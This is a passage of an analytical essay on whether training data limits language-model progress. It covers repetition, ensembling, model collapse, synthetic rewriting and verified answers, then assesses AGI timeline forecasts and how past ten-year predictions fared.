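That date assumes developers choose the model size that makes the best use of their training budget. But they often train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. If the largest models were trained at five times the recommended ratio, they would need √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, and the date would move to 2027. At 100 times the ratio, the stock would already have run out in 2025.

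### Where the forecast stands

Villalobos and colleagues expected growth by a factor of 2.4, which would have taken the largest training sets from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 36 trillion in 2025. That year, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including images and video. Demand was growing about as fast as expected.

Another year of the same growth would give about 86 trillion tokens in 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their training sets. Patel's range for the leading models is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At the low end, 2028 still looks reasonable, but at the high end, somebody may already have used most of the good public text. Token counts are also becoming a worse guide to how much human text has been used, because models write a growing share of training sets like Qwen3's.

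The failed 2022 forecast was based on an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from books, papers and similar sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could work better than those curated sources, which multiplied the estimate by five, and that models could be trained on the same text repeatedly with little loss in performance, which multiplied it by another two to five. The web hadn't grown much in the meantime, so most of the extra supply came from better ways of using it.

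Progress could continue after the text ran out, because developers can train bigger models on the same text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", but Epoch AI estimates that bigger models alone could bring gains equal to those from up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. The scaling law implies a similar figure. Unlimited parameters could improve a model as much as training on about 8.5 times as much text and growing the model in proportion, which would take about 8.5², or 72, times the compute.

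Finding more human text wouldn't postpone the shortage for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, mostly private. Demand grows so fast that adding them would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, and training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy. Paying people to write is worse value. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

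### Reading the same text again

Repetition is the cheapest way to stretch a collection. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models in 2023, some of them on the same text many times. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarized their results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

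D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of training passes over them after the first. Four passes in total are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

The formula never predicts that repeating data will harm a model, so it is too optimistic about heavy repetition. A model trained too many times on a small collection of text starts to memorize the exact wording and gets worse at predicting new text, which researchers call overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs.

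Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect more directly by training comparison models on fresh text at each size. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The size of the model mattered a great deal when they kept the text fixed. On a billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong found that the harm depends on

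z = (number of passes − 1) × parameters / different tokens

so a larger model can reread just as often if its collection grows with it.

If this holds for the largest models, repeating data a few times should do them little harm. Suppose a model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for a leading one, is trained four times on the same 100 trillion different tokens. Then z is 0.15, and the damage predicted by Chai and Xiong's formula would be barely above the smallest difference they could measure. This is a very large extrapolation, since their main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters. Still, the result supports the allowance for repetition in the estimate of the stock.

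Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a small amount of text if compute cost nothing. They used 200 million tokens, close to the number of words that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. With ordinary methods, more passes or more parameters eventually made the model worse, and the best loss was 3.75. They then made three changes:

1. They strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorizing. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger models kept improving, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.
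2. They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.
3. They combined the two, using larger models and more of them. The estimated limit fell to 3.17.

The probability the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 2.4 percent to 4.2 percent. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The factor of 5.17 is extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models, but an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each gave a factor of 3.75.

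An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run, so Kim and colleagues distilled it into a single small model, which trained on the ensemble's output as well as the original text and kept 83 percent of the benefit. They also tried ensembling on an existing model that needed more training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent across three mathematics tests, while a standard run on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent.

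These are large savings, and they came from methods that researchers had known for decades but rarely used in pre-training because text was plentiful. It is less certain that the savings would hold at a useful scale. Kim and colleagues predict that the advantage will persist, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and a leading developer has thousands of times more text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of rereading the same text. They delay overfitting by changing the training task, for instance by hiding some tokens or having the model predict the text from right to left, and they aim for hundreds of useful passes.

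### Do models that learn from models collapse?

Chatbots can write more text in a year than developers could ever use. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the best-known warning against training on such text, shows that quality declines from generation to generation when each model trains on the previous one's output. This is partly due to sampling. A phrase that occurs once in a million sentences may not appear in the text the first model writes, in which case the second model cannot learn it. Each generation loses more of the rare material and adds its own mistakes.

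Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that these experiments usually discarded the old data at every step, which no developer would do. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous collection, the loss rose steadily, and by the tenth generation one model was writing sentences like "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. To check whether the larger collection explained the difference, they also replaced the old stories with an equally large amount of generated text. Quality still declined, though more slowly.

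They proved why in a simple case, fitting a straight line to noisy data. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the error is n times the original. If the data accumulates, the i-th generation makes up only 1/i of the collection and adds 1/i² as much error. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original, never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow.

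Their experiments have two weaknesses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, and the models had at most 125 million parameters. For pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the later models stopped drawing details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but they asked whether the error keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixtures with an equal amount of real data. A mixture can be worse than the same amount of human text without getting worse indefinitely. For a developer with no human text left to add, the useful comparison is between the human text alone and the same text with other data added. *Position* (2025), a paper on how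 researchers misunderstand model collapse, makes the related point that the error can stay bounded even as synthetic data accumulates and the share of real data falls towards zero. There are exceptions in theory. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) describes models that collapse severely even when the old data is kept.

### Rewriting the web

To make more training data, developers usually give a model a web page and ask for a new version, such as a tutorial, a list of questions and answers or an encyclopedia article. The facts come from the page, which limits how far the new text can drift.

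Such rewrites work best when mixed with the original text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures across more than a thousand models and found the best results at about 30 percent rewritten text. Rewritten text alone did worse than ordinary web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that original web text remained essential for common sense and variety of language. The instructions for rewriting mattered most, and a rewriter with more than a billion parameters was rarely much better than a smaller one.

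*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) included the compute used for rewriting in the total compute budget. At 10^22 FLOP, the best share for predicting general text was 32 percent. The resulting 22-billion-parameter model needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte of test text, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on web pages alone.

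The rewriter in that experiment was SmolLM2, a small model trained on 11 trillion tokens, over 300 times the number recommended for its size. The new model did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the training compute, so a model can learn from a rewriter and surpass it. But SmolLM2 had trained on much better code and mathematics than the new model's web pages contained, and for those subjects the best share of rewritten text rose to 100 percent. In those subjects, rewriting seems to have passed on material from SmolLM2's training data more than it created new data.

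Their second experiment mostly rules this out. They took 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a rewriter on it, and had it rewrite the same text. The only outside help was 1,000 example documents rewritten by a stronger model. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. It beat the best model trained on the originals alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters.

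Rewriting existing text can help a language model learn, even when it adds no new information. Seeing one fact in four wordings helps the model separate the fact from the wording, as a student may understand a second textbook better than the first. A perfect learner would gain nothing from the rewrites, but language models need many examples to learn something, and rewriting uses extra compute to make up for that.

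Synthetic text brings useful but limited gains. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, went back to 200 million tokens and had a larger model rephrase each document up to 32 times. This helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and further versions seemed unlikely to add much. Inserting generated explanations into each original to make one very long document raised the factor to 1.80. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) claims up to 5.2 times the effective tokens of plain repetition, for a model with a tenth of the text it should have had.

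Companies already make synthetic training text on a large scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rewriting method used in preparing a 7-trillion-token collection for a single 4.5-billion-parameter model. It also warns that good synthetic text takes many careful choices and that no single technique is enough.

### Turning checked answers into data

Rewriting can only restate what somebody has already written. When a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, developers can use compute to generate worked solutions that nobody has written. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem 5 percent of the time. If it makes 100 attempts at one such problem, about five will be right, and there is a 99.4 percent chance of at least one. The program discards the wrong answers, and the model learns from the rest. It may then solve 20 percent of such problems and can start on harder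 ones.

All of this depends on a quick, inexpensive and reliable check. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, verify every line of a formal proof, or run code against its tests, millions of times a day. No program can tell whether a negotiation went as well as it could have, and a person who can tell needs an hour and must be paid. Even for code the checks are imperfect, as Reed's SWE-bench example shows.

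For other work, somebody has to build the training tasks first. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a maker of RL environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that human expertise was the main limit on the supply of these environments. One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Designing those tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." The same is true of many other fields, and he warned that anyone who expands too quickly will "just produce slop."

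According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on data from outside suppliers has risen within two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Companies also use their own staff and chips to make data, so the real gap is smaller. By some guesses, data generation uses about 20 percent of all compute, which would add billions of dollars to each company's spending on data. These figures are rough, and the companies publish little that could be used to check them.

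### Recording people at work

Will Depue, who has worked on models at OpenAI, responded to the same shortage in a 2026 essay by arguing that data about work should be collected on a very large scale, because the speed of automation will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it." He is concerned about coverage, since much of what a claims adjuster or a plant manager knows isn't written down, and most of the records that do exist are kept inside companies.

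His readers largely agreed about the need but doubted that companies would cooperate. One argued that records of how a firm works become more valuable as they become scarcer, which gives the firm more reason to keep them to itself. This reader expected large businesses to insist that an AI supplier store none of their data, and to switch suppliers if they suspected it did. The reader added that many of the publishers who sold text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it. Another reader, who talks to companies trying to introduce Claude, said that these companies can hardly describe their own workflows.

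Recording people would avoid the need for descriptions, and Davidson's calculation suggests that a thousand volunteers could produce centuries of experience within months. McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured for current training methods to use in raw form, though he allows that this could change. Reed gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained each step aloud, he would expect months of recording before training could begin, then a failed first attempt, then more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

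The first reader proposed a different solution, a model that keeps learning inside a customer's business and never sends what it learns back to its developer. This would avoid the ownership problem. But it would require the efficient learning that current models lack, so for now it isn't an alternative to collecting data.

### Is data the bottleneck, then?

One argument that data is the bottleneck is that developers used to take it from the web for free and now pay billions of dollars a year for it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data "the true limiting factor", arguing that compute can grow without limit while web text grows slowly.

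Companies' total spending on data is weak evidence for or against a shortage, because a sensible company buys more data and compute until another dollar on either would help equally, not until it has spent the same on both. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that if data became the bottleneck, it would expect companies to spend more on data than on compute. They still spend far less, but spending on data can stay low during a severe shortage if the right experts aren't available at any price.

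The opposing case is that models have kept improving even though text was supposed to run out in 2024. Filtering, repetition, rewriting and checked answers all reduced the need for new text. This case seems the stronger one for the quantity of general text, since most of these substitutes consist of better methods and more compute, which the bottleneck claim ranks below data.

However, the substitutes may not last long. If the 5.17-fold gain from ensembles and the 1.80-fold gain from extended documents multiplied fully and held for the largest models, they would stretch the stock of data by a factor of 9.3. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, that would cover about two and a half years of growth.

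The bottleneck claim is much stronger for work that nobody has recorded. Training a model again on the same data, or on rephrased versions of it, won't teach it how a particular factory schedules repairs if that information was never in the data.

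## Where do the ten-year estimates come from, and how have they fared?

Human-level AI could be decades away if somebody still has to collect data for most kinds of work, but it could come much sooner if a better way of learning would make most of that data unnecessary. To turn either view into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much data a system needs, or how long it will take to find a method that needs less.

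### Seconds of a life

One way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to compare datasets with human experience. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a chapter of his book on deep learning, Giacaglia (2022) charts the sizes of several datasets, including ImageNet, against the number of seconds between a person's birth and college graduation, which is about 700 million for someone who graduates at 22. He concludes that datasets already match what people take in over a lifetime. He also reports that John Carmack, a video game programmer who moved into AI research, expects signs of AGI in about a decade.

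Giacaglia doesn't derive his ten-year estimate from the chart. If anything, the chart implies that data is no longer an obstacle, which leaves computing power, and another of his charts shows artificial networks still far smaller than the human brain. He also treats one training example as equivalent to one second of experience, which is arbitrary. A photograph is a single still image, while a second of a child's life includes movement, sound, touch and the results of what the child just did. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, more than 400 times the number of seconds in those 22 years, and hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. Choosing a different unit gives a different answer, so the comparison can't support an early date or a late one.

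### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra did derive a date, in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, her 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and then asked when somebody could afford it. Her main method multiplies three quantities:

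training compute = F × H × D

- F is the FLOP that the model uses in a "subjective second", the time in which a person would do the same amount of thinking. Her central figure, based on estimates of what the brain computes, was about 10^16.
- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a small change has made the model better or worse.
- D is the number of trials of that length. It grows with the number of parameters P, roughly as P^0.8.

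In next-word prediction, a trial lasts about a second because the right answer is the next word on the page. Someone learning to run a company may wait months to find out whether a decision was good.

Suppose a model about as powerful as a brain runs at 10^16 FLOP per second and needs 10^14 trials, roughly the number her formula gives. If each trial lasts one second, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^30 FLOP. It takes 10^33 FLOP if each trial lasts 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), and 10^36 if each lasts a million seconds (about 12 days). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

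Cotra assumed, roughly, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed about as often, and that the biggest developer would double its spending every two years. Together, these give that developer about 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year. Raising the compute requirement 1,000 times, or about ten doublings, therefore delays the date by nearly eight years. Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, the same increase delays it by more than twelve years. So the date depends heavily on what kind of data would be good enough. If a model can learn everything it needs from one-second trials, transformative AI could arrive decades earlier than if it has to practise week-long projects.

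Nobody could measure the horizon length H, so Cotra spread her probability over short, medium and long horizons and several other approaches. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she had come to think training might not need long trials.

Other inputs can change the date too. If algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models, a 1,000-fold gap closes in about four years instead of eight. Under Hoffmann's advice of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with the 300 trillion parameters that Cotra had in mind would need 6 × 10^15 tokens. If a token counts as a trial, that is 60 times as many trials as in the example, which adds four or five years.

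Another of Cotra's anchors assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3's training used a third of that, and outside estimates put GPT-4's at about twenty times as much. Cotra gave this anchor little weight, and she seems to have been right to. The gap between 10^24 and 10^30 comes mostly from data, since the model in the example trains on 100,000 times as many seconds of experience as the person.

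Her formula includes the computation needed to process the data but not the difficulty of getting it, which is the forecast's weakest point if data is scarce. In the example with 17-minute trials, the model needs 10^17 seconds of experience, or about 3 billion years. No one has that much recorded work. If simulations can't supply the rest, her date is too early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's total is little help in predicting what a future method will need. Both objections seem fair, and the model provides no way to weigh one against the other. Still, critics can see which number in the model to change, which they can't do with an analogy.

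### Waiting for a method nobody has

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a much shorter forecast in a November 2025 interview with Patel. Asked when a system would learn as well as a person and then become superhuman, he answered, "I think like 5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045.

Sutskever reasoned that pre-training will run out of data, and he doubted that scaling up another hundredfold would transform what models can do. He thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution may explain why people see and move so well, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming in the same way. Since people also learn those quickly and reliably, he suspects that they have a better general method of learning,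 which a machine could copy.

So his forecast depends on how long it will take to find that method. He said he had ideas about it but couldn't discuss them, which means outsiders can't check why the range runs from 5 to 20 years. He did say the problem could be harder if human neurons do more computation than researchers think.

He was less worried about having enough compute for the search. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. But if ideas are the scarce input, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, because the wait for an idea doesn't fall smoothly as chip prices do.

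Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified that current methods would keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). These claims are consistent because his milestone is a system that learns as well as a person. A company that paid for training data on every job in the economy might automate all of them without building such a system. The best evidence for an earlier date would be a machine that learns a wide range of unfamiliar work from a few examples. GPT-6 Astra's results on new puzzle games are a small step in that direction, though only within one kind of task.

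Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had given his estimate a month earlier, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*. He wanted an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, that could do the job of an employee or intern. He thought the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about ten years.

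Patel asked Karpathy why he estimated a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching how people's predictions turned out, that the problems seemed difficult but solvable, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

That is an honest answer, and it doesn't base the ten years on any claim about data. Karpathy does have an unusual view of data. He thinks pre-training gives a model both knowledge and the ability to solve problems, and that too much knowledge may interfere with that ability, because agents rely on what they remember and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". If he is right, progress depends partly on making models remember less of their data.

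At the time, people considered Karpathy a pessimist. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling his own timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), he tried the latest coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Decoder reports that he complained that agents would write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do, but called the change a huge improvement overall. He had relied on an intuition built on 15 years of experience, and had not foreseen this large change only weeks before it happened. He doesn't seem to have published a new date for AGI. Coding was only one item on his list, and a model that writes better code may still retain nothing when the session ends.

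### What the 2026 forecasts are about

The larger surveys and forecasting projects give dates from 2027 to 2050. Much of the spread comes from what they ask.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 in its spring 2026 survey, under the demanding definition that a system must beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, found a median of 2042 among those who answered in December 2024. On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, the combined forecast in July 2026 for the first general AI system was October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test with questioners who are trying to expose it as a machine, score well on academic and programming tests, and assemble a complicated model car.

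The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts narrower milestones on the way to general intelligence. The main one in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to a brief news item, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

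*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the newest forecast, came out on November 10. It concerns a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AIs than the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters on the team now think this will probably happen in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

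| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or likely date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of language, exam, coding and robotics tests | October 2032 | None |
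| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human researchers than its AI | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Someone could believe all five rows at once, because a company might automate its research in 2027 while lawyers and plant managers keep their jobs until 2050 because nobody had recorded what they do. Small changes in wording can also change the estimates. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023 using two similar-sounding questions, the median estimate was 2047 for machines doing every task better than people and 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation.

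None of the five comes from an explicit estimate of how much data general intelligence needs. The survey and Metaculus figures are medians of many people's judgements. Some of those people surely thought about data, but you can't tell their reasons from a median.

The AI Futures forecasts come from measured trends. The group's original model used time horizons, a measure from the nonprofit METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI can complete about half the time. The forecasters chose the time horizon an automated coder would need and worked out when models would reach it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it isn't clear what that horizon should be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added estimates based on revenue and on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers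 work with AI than without it. For uplift, they work out how long the amount above 1 takes to double. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would reach 3 after two doublings, because the amount above 1 would grow from 0.5 to 2.

The group's forecasts have changed considerably. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding in 2027. In January 2026 the group moved that date to the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported. Ten months later it returned its coding forecast to 2027, mostly because of a METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

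Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce that estimate, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. The estimate also concerns scores on well-specified tests, where data is easiest to make. The magazine quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also agreed that the debate urgently needs much more and much better evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. He adds that Patel, who made the case for the data gap in June, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

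Before the METR report, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave "powerful AI" around a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027, while Anthropic officially expected it by then.

A data shortage affects forecasts of this kind only once it slows the trend. If checkable coding tasks stay plentiful, uplift and revenue can keep rising until AI companies need data on work that no program can check. What happens then depends on whether Davidson or Reed is right about automated research. According to Transformer, those who think an AI could learn most jobs from a little real-world data expect it to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while those who think it needs a lot expect that to take perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 or more.

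### Wissner-Gross after ten years

Wissner-Gross suggested in Edge that the right training data might let machines write long creative works, complete standardized exams and pass the Turing test "in a few years", using algorithms and hardware that might already exist.

He was close to right about exams. In an Allen Institute for AI contest that ended in early 2016, hundreds of teams built programs to answer multiple-choice science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. The best program got 59 percent. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored over 90 percent on the diagram-free questions in New York's science exam for that age group. Professional exams took longer. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, though researchers disputed how highly it would have ranked among human candidates.

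The Turing test took nine years, which is longer than "a few" usually means. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. The test on Metaculus lasts two hours and is much harder.

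Long creative writing is difficult to score. In 2025, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked readers to compare passages by trained writers with AI passages in the style of well-known authors. Readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human versions to those of ordinary chatbots, but such readers preferred the AI versions after the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works. That fits Wissner-Gross's point about the right dataset. However, the passages were at most 450 words long, and a novel has to stay coherent for 200 times that length.

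He was less accurate about the algorithms. Aristo's jump came mainly from language models built on the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, a year after his essay. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are also based on it. The LSTMs of 2016 might have reached the same scores, but they would probably have needed far more compute, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

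His claim about hardware holds up better than one might expect. Nvidia announced a chip in April 2016 that could do about 20 trillion low-precision operations a second. At a third of that speed, 10,000 of these chips could have done the calculations for GPT-3 in about 50 days. Nobody would have paid for such a run in 2016, and connecting that many chips would have been a serious problem, but the chips existed. GPT-4, by outside estimates, took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, so it would have needed nearly ten years on the same machines.

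So he picked the right tasks, but he was somewhat early on most of them and wrong that the algorithms were ready. That last claim was the part of the forecast that followed from his argument about datasets, so the successes support the argument less than they first appear to.

### Marcus after ten years

In his essay of May 2016, Marcus left open whether the problems he listed would take ten years to solve or fifty. But he did describe a bad outcome for "ten years from now" (a period that ended in May 2026), in which personal assistants work better and cars can handle some highway driving, but people still can't trust either. In that case, he warned, the public might lose heart and there might be another AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse.

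Marcus gave summaries as an example of something machines were nowhere near doing in a way he could trust. Chatbots now summarize articles for millions of people, usually well. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten models on nearly 5,000 summaries of scientific texts. The models' summaries were almost five times as likely as human ones to state a finding more broadly than the original, for example by omitting that a drug had worked only in a particular group of patients. In a study the European Broadcasting Union published the same year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45 percent. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and the new ones probably make fewer mistakes. Still, "can summarize but not in a way that you trust" was a fair description as late as 2025.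 Marcus was mostly right about this, though he underestimated how useful an untrusted summary would be.

Marcus was right about home robots. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 robot for household chores, and planned for an employee to steer it remotely through tasks it hadn't learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter visited, a person was controlling the robot in every chore she saw. Research robots have got further. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, showed one that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it made many mistakes. The robot improved as the company added training data from more homes, and with data from about 100 homes it did nearly as well as a robot trained in the test home itself. For home robots, the problem may indeed be a shortage of varied data, which would support both Marcus's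 pessimism and the bottleneck claim.

Driverless cars are his clearest miss, although not a complete one. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million such miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same places and found 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. The crash data comes from legally required reports. Marcus had imagined that cars would manage highways first and fail elsewhere. Waymo started with city streets instead, and didn't offer the general public freeway rides until November 2025.

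The remaining failures are much like the ones he described. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many of its cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Power cuts are about as rare in driving data as parades. But on ordinary trips the cars are now safer than human drivers, which is more than he seemed to expect from this approach by now. It is harder to tell whether big data made them safer, because Waymo also relies on detailed maps, laser sensors, simulation and remote staff who can advise a car in situations its software can't handle.

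His warning of another AI winter was entirely wrong. Investment is larger than ever, even though two of his three technologies still fall short of what he would trust. He had said that the big internet companies might do well for five more years with systems that are 80 percent correct, and they have done so for ten. People have been willing to pay a great deal for a program that makes mistakes, provided they can check its work or don't much mind the errors.

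### How good is the record?

Ten-year predictions go back almost to the beginning of AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Every prediction made up to late 2016 that human-level AI would arrive within ten years has already proved wrong.

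Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known study of this record in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the proportion was about the same for old and new predictions. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. If experts know no more than other people about when it will arrive, and the predicted date keeps moving further into the future, there is little reason to trust an expert's next estimate.

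Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the same predictions into groups, people who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave clearly earlier dates than other AI researchers, and futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. This suggests that the people most likely to make public predictions lean towards early dates, since someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it and write about it. A collection of published statements will therefore look more optimistic than the field as a whole. The comparison doesn't show whether any group's dates were right.

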